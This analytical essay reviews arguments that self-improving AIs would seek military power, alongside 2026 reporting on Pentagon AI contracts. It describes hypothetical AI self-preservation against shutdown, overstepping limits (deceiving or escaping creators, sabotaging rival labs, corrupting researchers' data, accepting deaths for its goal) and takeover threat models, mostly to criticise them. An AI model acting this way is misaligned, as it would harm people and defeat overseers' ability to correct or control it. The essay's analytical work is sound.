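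Even a small improvement in a well-defined game takes a lot of testing to confirm. On the advice of the chess programmer Sergey Markov, the authors say that it takes more than 10,000 games to verify with high confidence that a new version of a chess program is 1 per cent better. They illustrate this with 5,050 wins and 4,950 losses. That result wouldn't give high confidence. If two programs are equally strong and there are no draws, the expected number of wins is 5,000, with a standard deviation of

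√(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 50.

A score of 5,050 is only one standard deviation above chance, and an equally strong program would do at least that well about one time in six. A program that wins 50.5 per cent of its games would need to play about 40,000 for its expected score to be two standard deviations above chance. If its advantage were half as large, it would need four times as many. (Draws would reduce the random variation, but the example has none.) Correcting the slip strengthens the original argument, because testing is even slower than claimed.

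Checking for hidden faults could slow self-improvement even more. Ten on-off settings have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have more than a million. If each new version is more complex, the number of tests may grow exponentially along with the AI's power and cancel much of the acceleration. Turchin and Denkenberger consider a model of this kind but say it has too many unknown parameters to be of practical use. Engineers rarely test every combination, though. They test the parts separately and accept some risk, and an AI in a hurry could do the same.

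Testing also has a limit that more testing can't remove. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic test can always finish, accept every real improvement and reject every false one. In their simplest case, the original program outputs 0 and a better one would output 1. They construct a candidate that first runs the test on itself. If the test accepts it, the candidate outputs 0, so the test has approved something no better than the original. If the test rejects it, the candidate outputs 1, so the test has rejected a real improvement. Making the test partly random doesn't remove the limit.

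This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that ordinary updates are untestable. Moser and colleagues say the proof's ingredients are classical. A cautious test can avoid bad updates by rejecting some good ones, and a test with a fixed time limit and a finite list of candidates can find every improvement in the score it measures. But that score may not be what anyone cares about. Moser and colleagues also construct a series of updates in which the measured score rises with every update while the true score falls. This second result is more troubling for an AI that goes through many versions, because no single test would reveal the decline.

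### Replacing itself

Turchin and Denkenberger distinguish two styles of self-improvement. In "evolution", the AI improves gradually by learning, adding computers, upgrading modules and writing subroutines. In "revolution", it radically changes its architecture, goal system or master algorithm, and then has to restart or hand over to a new program. They expect an AI to prefer evolution when it can, because a revolution could break it or change its goals. A young AI might take the risk because it has creators and rivals to overcome.

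The manuscript is inconsistent about revolutions. It says they produce most of the gains, but its table gives the largest gains to hardware and learning, which it classes as evolution. It also says that an AI short of time might have to postpone revolutions because they take long preparation, but elsewhere that the threat of termination would push an AI into them. Perhaps this depends on the deadline, since an AI could prepare a new design in a year but not in an hour. The inconsistency matters because the 2018 article relies on the manuscript's account of AIs under pressure.

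In a revolution, an AI also faces what the manuscript calls the halting-rebellion tradeoff. If a program edits the code it is running, it may overwrite the instruction it is about to execute and crash. If it edits a copy instead, it must either restart as the copy or run both versions at once, which leaves two AIs of similar power, one of which must be shut down. The second version is the harder problem, because a crash seems manageable. Ordinary software replaces parts of itself with backups in place, and the manuscript mentions reverting to the old version as a safeguard.

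Turchin and Denkenberger call the original AI the parent and the new version the child. The parent has to solve the alignment problem again, for a child more capable than itself. It has to check that the child performs better, has no serious bugs, won't halt and shares its values, and it must be able to switch the child off before the child can resist. If the child passes, the parent then has to switch itself off. Either could refuse to be shut down. A large improvement would be easy to demonstrate in a few tests but would also make the child harder to control.

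The manuscript includes a rule, based on earlier work by Carl Shulman, for when an AI that is trying to take over would leave itself alone. It won't improve itself if

p₁ > p₂ × p₃,

where p₁ is its chance of taking over as it is, p₂ is its chance after extensive self-improvement, and p₃ is the chance that the improvement doesn't destroy it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that p₂ is 0.8 and p₃ is 0.5. Their product is 0.4, so an AI with a 0.5 chance of success as it stands should not take the risk. If its developers plan to shut it down next week and its chance falls to 0.1, it should. The rule leaves out the possibility that the improved AI survives and takes over for some other purpose. If there were only an even chance that the goal would survive as well, the product would fall to 0.2.

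The authors do see some hope that the first human-level AI, even if people built it on a flawed theory of safety, might correct the theory before building the next AI. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, gives a reason to doubt this. If people hand alignment over entirely to an AI, building that AI is the last alignment work they do. If it has the wrong values, it would have no reason to give its successors better ones.

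One successful check wouldn't cover later generations either. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that once a system revises the mechanism that chooses its successors, guarantees that held for the old mechanism need checking again. The new one might use looser standards or evaluate changes that the old one ruled out. The survey also cites early experiments in which alignment-related behaviour shifted over a short series of updates, which is some evidence that the goal-drift problem isn't confined to hypothetical superintelligences.

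### Might an AI decline to improve?

The parent's problem could be a reason not to have a child. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a more capable AI threatens the AI that creates it for the same reasons that it threatens people. (He uses words like "fear" as shorthand for how such a system would act.)

Salib argues that copying the parent's goal into the child may not be an easy answer, because an AI may not have learned the goal for which its developers rewarded it. In one experiment he describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual world where there were always more chests than keys. They then put it in a world with twice as many keys as chests. The AI had learned to value keys, so it collected all of them before opening the last chest, though half were worthless.

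Suppose that developers reward an AI for making paper clips, and it learns to value bending metal. It trains a better AI with the same reward, and the new one discovers that casting clips is faster and learns to value casting. The second AI is an improvement for the developers, but for the first AI it is a powerful rival that diverts metal from bending. The first AI could avoid this if it could copy the goal it actually learned, but that goal is scattered across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret.

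Salib extends the argument to some levels that the manuscript treats as safer. If an AI's goal is to maximize the metal that *it* bends, an exact copy would compete with it for metal. Faster hardware is less risky, but a mind that ran many times faster might develop different priorities.

Whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognizing the danger, improving itself and aligning a successor. Salib thinks they will come in that order, from easiest to hardest. Most people can follow the argument that a smarter AI might be dangerous, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time once AIs reach roughly human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say". A small number of such AIs might cooperate to slow down human researchers, for example by corrupting their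 data.

The argument is a good reason not to take self-improvement for granted, but recognizing a danger doesn't always lead to avoiding it. Some people build AI despite their own warnings, and the rule about p₁, p₂ and p₃ shows why an AI might gamble too. If it expects its developers to replace it soon, a successor that shares some of its goals may be better than one that shares none. Salib names the economist Joshua Gans as the only academic to have formally examined an AI's incentives to improve itself. Turchin and Denkenberger had raised much the same problem informally, and drew the more modest conclusion that an AI would prefer small, safe changes.

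A more basic problem is that AIs may not get to choose. Salib accepts that people could push AI past human level, and he excludes tools that are unaware of their own goals. In 2026 people still decide whether to build the next system, so neither continued progress nor a slowdown would test his prediction.

### Which levels AI systems use in 2026

Most current work falls in the middle of the manuscript's stack of levels, and people still complete the cycle of improvement. According to *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), AI agents used in AI research now engineer machine-learning systems, write the low-level programs that make graphics chips run efficiently, discover algorithms and redesign the software around other agents. In the manuscript's terms, they help with training, optimize code, write new subprograms and get more out of existing hardware. But the efficiency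 of the research process that produces these gains has mostly stayed the same. Full recursion would require agents to improve that process too, and it is unclear how well existing self-improving systems would do this for frontier AI.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates three claims: that AI can assist research, that better AI assists it more effectively, and that the process can continue largely without people. Evidence that AI can assist research does not establish either of the other two claims.

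There is now plenty of evidence that AI assists researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that researchers at the AI company Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, though it describes this as probably an overestimate. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, the model did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for the company's models from 2025. This also fits the second claim, since the newer model helps more than the older ones did. But running a research programme takes much more than choosing the better next step more often, and the figures come from the company that makes the model.

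Forecasts of what comes next vary widely, both in the events they cover and in the odds they give. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that in August 2025 experts and experienced forecasters gave an 8 to 20 per cent chance that the growth of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple in speed by 2029. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. An AI could build a successor without progress becoming three times as fast.

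Conitzer, a computer scientist, tried a small version of the experiment as an ordinary user by asking a commercial AI to train the largest language model it could from scratch. It did so from a single prompt, and when he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated several, with some success. The resulting model was far weaker than the AI that made it, as one would expect with so little computing power. The test shows that an AI can carry out many of the steps by itself, but not that it can produce a successor better than itself. Conitzer finds less direct evidence for that, though he notes that a few important algorithmic ideas might be enough if a company supplied the computers.

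The levels interact through their need for computers. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), researchers at the Oxford organization Forethought distinguished three feedback loops, in which AI might improve its software, the design of its chips, or the industry that produces them. The software loop corresponds to the manuscript's levels of learning and code, and it could run on existing machines. The other two loops involve hardware and would be slower to start. An AI company that automated its programming might therefore progress rapidly for a while, until the supply of chips or the length of its experiments held it back.

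Human involvement also limits self-improvement, but perhaps not reliably. In Conitzer's view, AI already seems to greatly speed up the development of new models, with people still doing some of the steps. He warns that if people end up only supplying hardware and approving proposals, they may keep approving changes they no longer understand because the AI argues that the changes are safe.

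## Why a self-improving AI would seek military power

People and machines could still stop an AI that had found a safe way to improve itself. In their chapter on military AI, Turchin and Denkenberger argue that this gives almost any ambitious AI a reason to arm itself, even one designed to do good.

### The argument in five steps

The authors don't number their premises, but the reasoning runs like this:

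1. Some AIs will aim at their own long-term existence, or will have goals that cover the whole Earth or have no limit in space or time.
2. These goals conflict with the goals of people, states or other AIs, and some of those rivals can block the AI or switch it off.
3. The AI therefore has a reason to gain power over its actual and possible rivals.
4. To gain that power it needs the means to defeat them, so it militarizes.
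5. None of this depends on what the AI's final goal is, so a benevolent AI would militarize too.

An AI might have the goal of eradicating malaria permanently. Some governments would refuse to let its drones in, its creators might become afraid and shut it down, and another company's AI might compete for the same laboratories. The AI would be more likely to eradicate malaria if it could overcome all these opponents.

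Turchin and Denkenberger list the enemies that such an AI would face:

- **Its creators**, who can confine it or turn it off. It might trick them or break out through a flaw in their software.
- **Nation states**, which hold most of the world's power. An AI that quietly disabled a country's nuclear weapons would hurt nobody, but that country would still regard it as an act of war.
- **Other teams building AI.** It might erase their hard drives, insert errors into their code or intimidate researchers with late-night phone calls.
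- **Other AIs**, if several appear close together.
- **Hypothetical enemies**, such as a rival that someone might build later or an alien AI somewhere in space.

The fifth step is the most disturbing. The authors say that a benevolent AI would prefer not to harm anyone, but that if its success were in doubt, it would accept some deaths for the sake of an enormous benefit. A little arithmetic with invented numbers shows how easily this could happen. Suppose an AI believes that its victory would save 8 billion lives, and it is considering an attack that would kill a million people. On a simple count of expected lives, the attack is worthwhile if it raises the chance of victory by more than

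1,000,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.0125 per cent.

Nobody could estimate the odds of conquering the world very precisely, so an error too small to notice could decide whether a million people die. Turchin and Denkenberger compare this calculation with that of the communists who justified millions of victims by the happiness of future billions, which never came. They also expect a young AI to choose simple and brutal plans, because it would have little time to look for better ones.

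### A very broad definition of militarization

Yampolskiy and a co-author argued in 2016 that an AI was unlikely to build its own military infrastructure, because that would make it too visible. They thought it would more likely seize existing nuclear weapons or build very small, sophisticated weapons of another kind, perhaps biological. In their chapter, Turchin and Denkenberger respond by redefining militarization as creating instruments that can kill an opponent or change its will without negotiation, together with strategic postures designed to win a contest for world domination.

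The first half of this definition comes from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who described war as a continuation of politics by other means. Turchin and Denkenberger read him as defining war by its effect on the enemy's will and existence, with tanks and casualties incidental. He distinguished wars for limited aims, which change the enemy's mind, from total wars, which leave the enemy helpless. Turchin and Denkenberger claim that the two kinds converge, because threatening an opponent's existence is the most effective way to change its mind. This doesn't fit history very well. Britain had nuclear weapons when it fought Argentina over the Falkland Islands in 1982, and it recovered the islands without threatening to destroy Argentina.

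The strategic postures come from Herman Kahn, an American theorist of nuclear war. A country can influence others with missiles it never fires, and an AI could likewise count as militarized without attacking anyone. This fits awkwardly with the words "without negotiation", since Turchin and Denkenberger say elsewhere that an AI might arm itself to improve its bargaining position.

The definition of militarization comes close to making the fourth step true automatically. At one point, Turchin and Denkenberger describe militarization as the construction of "all instruments needed for such a win". If the word means that, then an AI that sets out to defeat its rivals militarizes by definition, and the fourth step adds nothing to the third.

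The narrower wording is more open to dispute. An AI could protect itself by keeping backup copies, hiding, buying what it needs or making itself too useful to switch off. None of these kills an opponent or overrides its will, so an AI that relied on them would be a counterexample. Turchin and Denkenberger would have to show that such methods usually fail, and they don't.

The broad definition also makes the conclusion sound worse than the argument supports. An AI that deletes a competitor's files has militarized in the chapter's sense, but the chapter's warnings are mostly about nuclear war, engineered diseases and doomsday machines. Connecting the two takes a separate argument. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that a weak and hurried AI would have only crude means available. This is plausible for some situations, but it applies to one stage of development, not to every ambitious AI.

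### Modest goals and trade

The first step of this argument doesn't seem to apply to an AI with a modest goal. If the malaria project covered a single island and ended in 2040, the AI would have no reason to fight distant governments. It would still have a reason to stay switched on until 2040, but the easiest way to do that might be to follow its instructions.

Turchin and Denkenberger have two replies. The first is that an AI with no plans for world domination would probably have little effect on world events, so we could ignore it. Their own 2018 article contradicts this, since it includes catastrophes that narrow AI could cause without any plan to rule. Their second, better reply is that an AI with unambitious or untidy goals will either lose to its rivals and disappear or behave for a time as if victory were all that mattered. They compare such an AI to civilians who put on uniforms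 in wartime. Victory is convenient to maximize because winning and losing are relatively easy to measure.

This second reply works only if at least one powerful rival is bent on domination and nobody else protects the modest AI from it. Most people and many small countries survive without being able to defeat their strongest neighbours, because laws, alliances and the neighbours' other interests discourage attacks. Turchin and Denkenberger would have to explain why an AI could not live under similar protection.

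An AI could also avoid conflict by trading. The chapter quotes a 2016 paper by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, who modelled agents that compete for resources. In their model, rational agents trade and cooperate only while they gain more that way than by taking the resources by force. In an invented example, a rival controls resources worth 100 to the AI, and trade would bring the AI 40 of that. If an attack has a 60 per cent chance of success and would use up resources worth 30, its expected value is 0.6 × 100 − 30 = 30, so the AI should trade. If the AI then improves itself until an attack would succeed 95 per cent of the time and use up only 10, the expected value rises to 85, and the AI should attack.

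So peace in this model depends on the balance of power. This is a difficulty for the chapter, because war matters most in a takeoff slow enough for rivals to remain strong, and trading with strong rivals is usually better than fighting them. In the example, though, the AI trades because the other side could inflict heavy losses on an attacker. Trade and deterrence may keep two armed AIs from fighting, but they give neither a reason to disarm.

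Turchin and Denkenberger derive the drive to militarize from two drives that Omohundro and Bostrom had already described. An AI needs weapons to protect itself and to take resources that others hold, so it is hard to see militarization as a goal on the same level as those two. But unlike them, it depends on the AI having enemies or worrying about hypothetical ones. An AI alone in the world would still need energy and would still have to avoid breaking down, but without such worries it would have no use for weapons. The chapter is most useful as a reminder that an AI's behaviour depends on who else is around and how strong they are.

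### What the formal results prove

The chapter has no mathematics. Others later tried to prove that AIs tend to seek power, and the best-known attempt is a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains their model in detail and criticizes it.

In the model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. Its power in a state *s* is, roughly, how well it could do from there on average across many possible goals:

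Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)].

V\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from *s*. R(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which the formula subtracts because power concerns only the future. E is the average over possible reward functions, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The first factor keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

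Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options have at least as much power for "most" reward functions, and that moving towards those states tends to be the best choice. For example, suppose an AI can either switch itself off or stay on, and staying on lets it reach either of two final states. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three outcomes, and in four of them the best outcome requires staying on. If staying on led to ten final states, the best outcome would require it in ten out of every eleven orderings.

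From this Turner and colleagues conjectured that agents who care about the distant future tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They didn't prove that part. Thorstad raises three objections to using the theorems as evidence of catastrophe:

- **They support a different claim.** An AI that resists shutdown would be hard to stop if it were trying to disempower humanity, but resistance to shutdown doesn't show that it would try. It might want to stay on in order to save the whales. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could reduce an AI's options, because it would have fewer agents to interact with.
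- **A trivial change reverses the result.** Designers could replace the single "off" state with a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same counting method, most agents would now choose to count sheep forever. Anyone who replies that a clever agent would see through the trick has admitted that counting states is a poor guide to what agents do.
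- **Rearranged rewards don't describe a real agent.** Someone who helps an old woman across the street could in theory have had values that favoured robbing her. That doesn't make it a matter of luck that he helps her, since his upbringing and his ability to learn shaped what he values.

The third objection matters most for predicting behaviour, but it assumes that training gives AIs reasonably good values. Thorstad's evidence for this is weak. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure, and it refused on moral grounds. A chatbot's answers in conversation don't tell us much about what a more capable system would do under pressure.

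In an online discussion of formal results like these, Turchin commented that the chapter had explored a similar idea. Another reader replied, correctly, that the chapter seemed to assume convergence and apply it to military strategy. The theorems couldn't supply the missing proof, because their model has only one agent and the chapter's argument is about rivals.

Thorstad doesn't discuss the chapter, but he draws a distinction that exposes its weakest point. He separates the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power, and both from the claim that it will pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. A benevolent AI presumably cares about more than one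 thing too. The third step of the chapter's argument leads to catastrophe only if the AI will sacrifice nearly everything else to win.

Turchin and Denkenberger could answer that an AI's scruples don't matter if it loses to AIs without them. Thorstad is concerned with what AIs would be motivated to do, while Turchin and Denkenberger are concerned with which AIs would survive a contest. Both could be right if most AIs would never try to take over but a few did and beat the rest. The danger would then depend less on what most AIs are like than on whether anyone can stop the exceptions.

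### Why foresight might not be enough

Turchin and Denkenberger raise the objection that a superintelligent AI should foresee where an arms race leads and hold back. They accept this for a single AI with no serious opponents, but argue that it fails when several rivals interact, because the result then depends on all of them. Their example is the nuclear arms race, which went ahead even though scientists from the Manhattan Project warned in 1945 that it could produce enough weapons to destroy humanity.

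Two AIs deciding whether to arm face a prisoner's dilemma. For example, each might get 3 points if neither arms and 2 if both do. If only one arms, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each AI scores higher by arming whatever the other does, so both arm and get 2 points, even though both can see that 3 was possible. Foresight helps only if they can also make an agreement and check that the other side keeps it.

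The 1945 example is weaker than it looks because the scientists who gave the warning did not decide how many bombs to build. Nuclear states later agreed to limit their weapons and inspect one another's, so foresight eventually had some effect. But by then they had built tens of thousands of warheads, and a race between AIs might leave much less time.

### The advantage of working with the owners

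The chapter's second argument concerns the AI's first enemy, its creators. Turchin and Denkenberger think it would be harder for an AI to turn on them before improving itself, as it does in the usual story. Escaping requires an AI to be small, agile and attentive to the outside world, while improving itself requires a large program, plenty of time and attention to its own workings. An AI that rebelled first would have to do both at once while its creators opposed it.

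An AI that works with its owners has fewer enemies. The owners can give it computers, protect it from outsiders, and restart it if it halts while changing its own code. So if many teams are competing, Turchin and Denkenberger expect a team whose AI cooperates fully to take the lead. The AI could still betray its owners after they have taken over the world together.

The argument so far is persuasive, but it favours any cooperative project, including a drug company's. Turchin and Denkenberger add that the AI gains most from owners who want power over the outside world, and that such owners will most likely be military or think like soldiers. They give no evidence for this, and in the same chapter they call the commercial sector the most innovative in AI design. They respond to this difficulty by saying that armed forces have rarely paid for basic science but have been quick to adopt promising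 results and fund their development, as they did with rockets and computers. They add that a government could also seize civilian research outright once its military value became clear.

Turchin and Denkenberger expect armed forces to be adopting AI at the same time, with narrow AI spreading from drones to logistics, targeting, communication and strategic planning, until the defence organization is itself largely an AI system. Even a private project might not be able to avoid military conflict. Foreign governments could regard any self-improving AI as a cyberweapon, and a weaker state that expected to lose everything might attack the laboratory first.

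While nobody knows how to control a powerful AI, even a reckless person who wants to rule the world has a reason to wait. A reliable method of control, which safety research aims to find, would remove that reason. Turchin and Denkenberger therefore worry that the first controlled AI would have the values of someone unusually ambitious and fond of risk, and they conclude that aligning an AI with its owner's goals isn't enough to make it safe. More recent work supports the general point. MINT Research's *AI in War and by the Military*, an undated literature review, describes a 2025 study of how a small group could use loyal AI systems to seize a state without depending on human supporters who might defect.

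### When the means displace the end

Turchin and Denkenberger fear that a militarized AI would never demilitarize, unlike civilians who fight in a war and usually return to civilian life afterward. It would have tested, ready-made tools for violence and weaker ones for negotiation, so it would tend to try violence first. They compare these tools to a country's arms industry, which may lobby for more military action. The AI could also keep finding enemies, first among its own copies and then among aliens that might not exist. It might postpone the good it was supposed to do until it controlled most of the universe, and never do it.

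Turchin and Denkenberger's main historical example is the Soviet Union. Communists promised to improve the lives of working people, then argued over whether socialism could survive in one country or needed a worldwide revolution. Stalin defeated Trotsky, who wanted the revolution, but in their account he later adopted the same expansionist aim. The Cold War then used up so much of the country's wealth that its economy failed, and the attempt to help workers had led to a risk of nuclear war.

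This leaves out a lot of history. The United States also armed heavily for forty years without ruining its economy, and central planning did much of the damage to the Soviet economy. The comparison with AI is also loose. The Soviet state consisted of millions of people with their own careers and interests, including officers and factory managers who benefited from military spending. A single AI might have no such interest groups within it.

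The chapter also treats two different dangers as one. In the first, the AI's goal changes, so that it comes to value weapons or victory for their own sake. This conflicts with another item on Bostrom's list, which Turchin and Denkenberger accept, that an AI has a reason to protect its goals from change. In the second, the AI's goal stays the same, but it keeps deciding that it isn't safe enough yet. This is closer to what they say about the Soviet Union, but it requires an AI that overrates remote threats, since one that gave hypothetical aliens a tiny probability would devote few resources to them.

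Machine learning offers some evidence for the first danger. Besides the system that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests, Thorstad describes an agent that learned to chop trees as fast as possible where they were plentiful, then cut down the forest in new surroundings. An AI trained to win simulated wars could make a similar mistake. Thorstad notes that these systems were very simple, and he expects broader training to make such mistakes rarer. But a system trained mainly for combat might not get that broader training.

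### Defence and frontier AI in late 2026

In 2018 Turchin and Denkenberger wrote that the main American technology companies had no direct connection with the military, but that has since changed. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage", among other purposes, for work ranging from combat and intelligence to logistics. All four contracts also provide for the company and the military to share information with each other.

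On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued a strategy memorandum on "Military AI Dominance". It relies on seven leading projects, which include AI-powered swarms and agents for managing battles, according to the department's summary. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) noted what the memorandum left out. The reasoning behind the strategy is that of a race, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth says in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that "Speed wins; speed dominates." One of the papers that MINT Research reviews warns that talk of a race between the United States and China may be self-fulfilling, because it gives both sides an excuse to neglect safety and adopt military AI faster.

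The chapter's second argument came closest to being tested in February 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the military use its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted the right to use it for "all lawful purposes". Claude was already running in classified systems, and Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* relays an Al Jazeera report that the military had used it in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

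Other companies took Anthropic's place. On 1 May the War Department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". The networks handle material up to the secret level and some that is more tightly restricted (Federal News Network, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, 2026). In September a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, said that about 90 per cent of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

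A court in California ruled in August that one designation of Anthropic was unlawful retaliation, but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld another by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026), the majority's reasons included that Anthropic trained the model, could in theory change it through updates, and had reportedly refused government tasks at times. Anthropic asked for a rehearing, which the government opposed on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

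The prediction that defence organizations would absorb AI has held up well, but the claim that military projects would lead has not. The Pentagon is buying models that companies developed largely for other customers, and some of its staff find the military versions inferior. One official told Vincent that with a Claude subscription he pays for himself, he could do at home in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems, where he can't build agents.

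Refusing the military's terms did not ruin Anthropic either. The company says its exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but Adevărul reports that its stock-market listing on 19 November raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous listing. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports that about 500 American government organizations use Claude, though the figure comes from Anthropic. This does not show who would lead if AI began to improve itself, because control of computers and protection from attack might then matter more than customers.

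The dispute also exposes a gap in Turchin and Denkenberger's argument, because they treat an AI's owners as one party with one set of aims. In 2026 the company that trained the model and the military that used it wanted different limits on it, and an AI that cooperated fully with one would sometimes have had to refuse the other. The Pentagon has tried to reduce such refusals. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that it asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates". That gives some support to the claim that defence work distorts an AI's values, though an AI that rarely refuses orders isn't the same as one that seeks conquest. In all these cases people decided to militarize the AI, so none of them shows that an AI would arm itself for its own purposes.

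### The peaceful alternatives

Turchin and Denkenberger end the chapter with four ways to avoid a violent takeover by AI, each described in a sentence or two.

The first option is not to build such an AI, and to enforce that decision with global bans. These would be hard to enforce. MINT Research summarizes a proposal to monitor the large, expensive computing centres that frontier training needs, which are hard to hide. But this would not catch people who combine weaker, existing tools into autonomous cyberweapons, and international institutions take years or decades to build. A ban that works on unwilling states must also include some way of changing their will without negotiation, which Turchin and Denkenberger call militarization.

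An "AI nanny", the second option, has the same problem in a stronger form. Ben Goertzel proposed it as a limited superintelligence under international control that doesn't improve itself, prevents anyone from building a dangerous AI and helps solve humanity's other problems. It could hardly stop a determined government or company without the means to overpower them. It would also have to remain the strongest AI in the world, even though its rivals could improve themselves. States would have to agree on who gives it orders. The case for it is that one supervised enforcer, even an armed one, may be safer than an open contest.

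Third, the world could create thousands or millions of AIs, so that none could dominate. Turchin and Denkenberger attribute this idea to OpenAI's founders. It is hard to reconcile with their warnings elsewhere in the chapter that AIs of similar strength might arm against one another and that many competitors tend to reduce to two. Several AI companies are now closely matched, and Michael said that the leading model changes every month and perhaps every week. But the Pentagon has responded by buying from several of them. Competition between suppliers makes the military less dependent on any one company but does not limit what it can do with their products.

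The last option is to build AIs that don't revise their goals or create new subgoals, so that no drive towards power can develop. An AI that never formed a subgoal would be of little use, since even booking a flight involves several, so designers would have to block only the dangerous ones. Turchin and Denkenberger call this solution local, because other AIs could gain an advantage by ignoring the restriction. Anthropic met a human version of this problem when it lost classified work over its limits on Claude and other companies took over. Those companies may still have kept some limits. OpenAI says that its own Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If those terms hold in practice, a restriction can last despite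 competition when enough competitors insist on it.

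## Rival AIs: how close together they arrive and how they might fight

An AI has much less reason to arm itself if it has no equals. Turchin and Denkenberger doubted Bostrom and Yudkowsky's view that the first self-improving AI would have no equals, and they made two estimates of how long it would be without a rival.

### Eight hours or seven days

In the chapter, Turchin and Denkenberger imagine 1,000 teams that succeed at random times within one year. They estimate a median of around eight hours between the first AI and the second, but admit that most such teams work on narrow AI. In the article, they count about ten main players such as Google, around 100 groups trying to build general AI, and probably thousands of individuals. They then assume 100 teams, all within two years of one another, and get a median of about seven days.

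Both figures look like the length of the period divided by the number of teams. A year has 8,766 hours, which gives 8.8 hours for 1,000 teams, and two years divided among 100 teams gives 7.3 days. These are means, not medians. If *n* teams succeed at random times in a period *T*, the chance that the first leads the second by more than *x* is

(1 − *x*/*T*)ⁿ.

Setting this equal to one half gives a median of about 0.69 × *T*/*n*, or 6 hours in the first case and 5 days in the second. The error doesn't weaken their argument, since the corrected figures put the rivals even closer together.

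The assumption of an even spread matters far more. If the 100 arrival times instead follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of half a year, about 95 of the teams still succeed within the same two years, and a new AI appears every four or five days near the middle of the curve. But the first team comes from the thin end of the curve, so its expected lead over the second is about 66 days. An even spread gives a similar lead if only the ten main players are counted.

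If an AI's capability doubled every week, a lead of 8.8 hours would make it 4 per cent more capable than its rival, a lead of seven days would make it twice as capable, and a lead of 66 days would make it almost 700 times as capable. Yampolskiy has argued that intelligence might grow only logarithmically, in which case the leader's advantage would shrink over time. If capability grew with the logarithm of the number of days since each AI started, an AI with a seven-day lead would be 36 per cent ahead after two weeks and less than 2 per cent ahead after 100 days.

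Turchin and Denkenberger also give reasons why the gap between rival AIs might be shorter than any model based on random timing suggests. A team that hears of a rival's launch may start its own AI before it is ready. The second team may learn from the first one's failures or steal its secrets, as Klaus Fuchs did for the Soviet nuclear programme. And if an AI escapes, its owners probably still have the code and could run a copy to hunt it down. The copy would be as capable as the original was when it escaped, even if other teams were far behind.

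Turchin and Denkenberger's examples of close races are the telephone and the return of samples from the Moon, but their chapter gets some details wrong. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed their telephone papers on 14 February 1876. The chapter gives 7 March, the date Bell received his patent. The Soviet probe Luna 15 took off three days before Apollo 11 and crashed while the American astronauts were on the Moon. It did not, as Turchin and Denkenberger write, try to land three days before Apollo 11. Both races were still close, but Turchin and Denkenberger chose them for that reason. By contrast, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did, even with Fuchs's help.

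### Leads among today's models

The research organization Epoch AI combines many test results into a single index of model capability, which roughly shows how closely AI developers now follow one another. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year until February 2024. The lead then changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. Epoch AI finds a longer gap between countries, with Chinese models trailing American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 and never by less than four.

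Seven weeks is much closer to the 66 days of the normal curve than to seven days or eight hours. But the comparison is loose, because leading an index isn't the same as taking off. The figures also depend on when companies release models, which they may delay or rush in response to a competitor. Some record-setting models displaced an earlier model from the same company.

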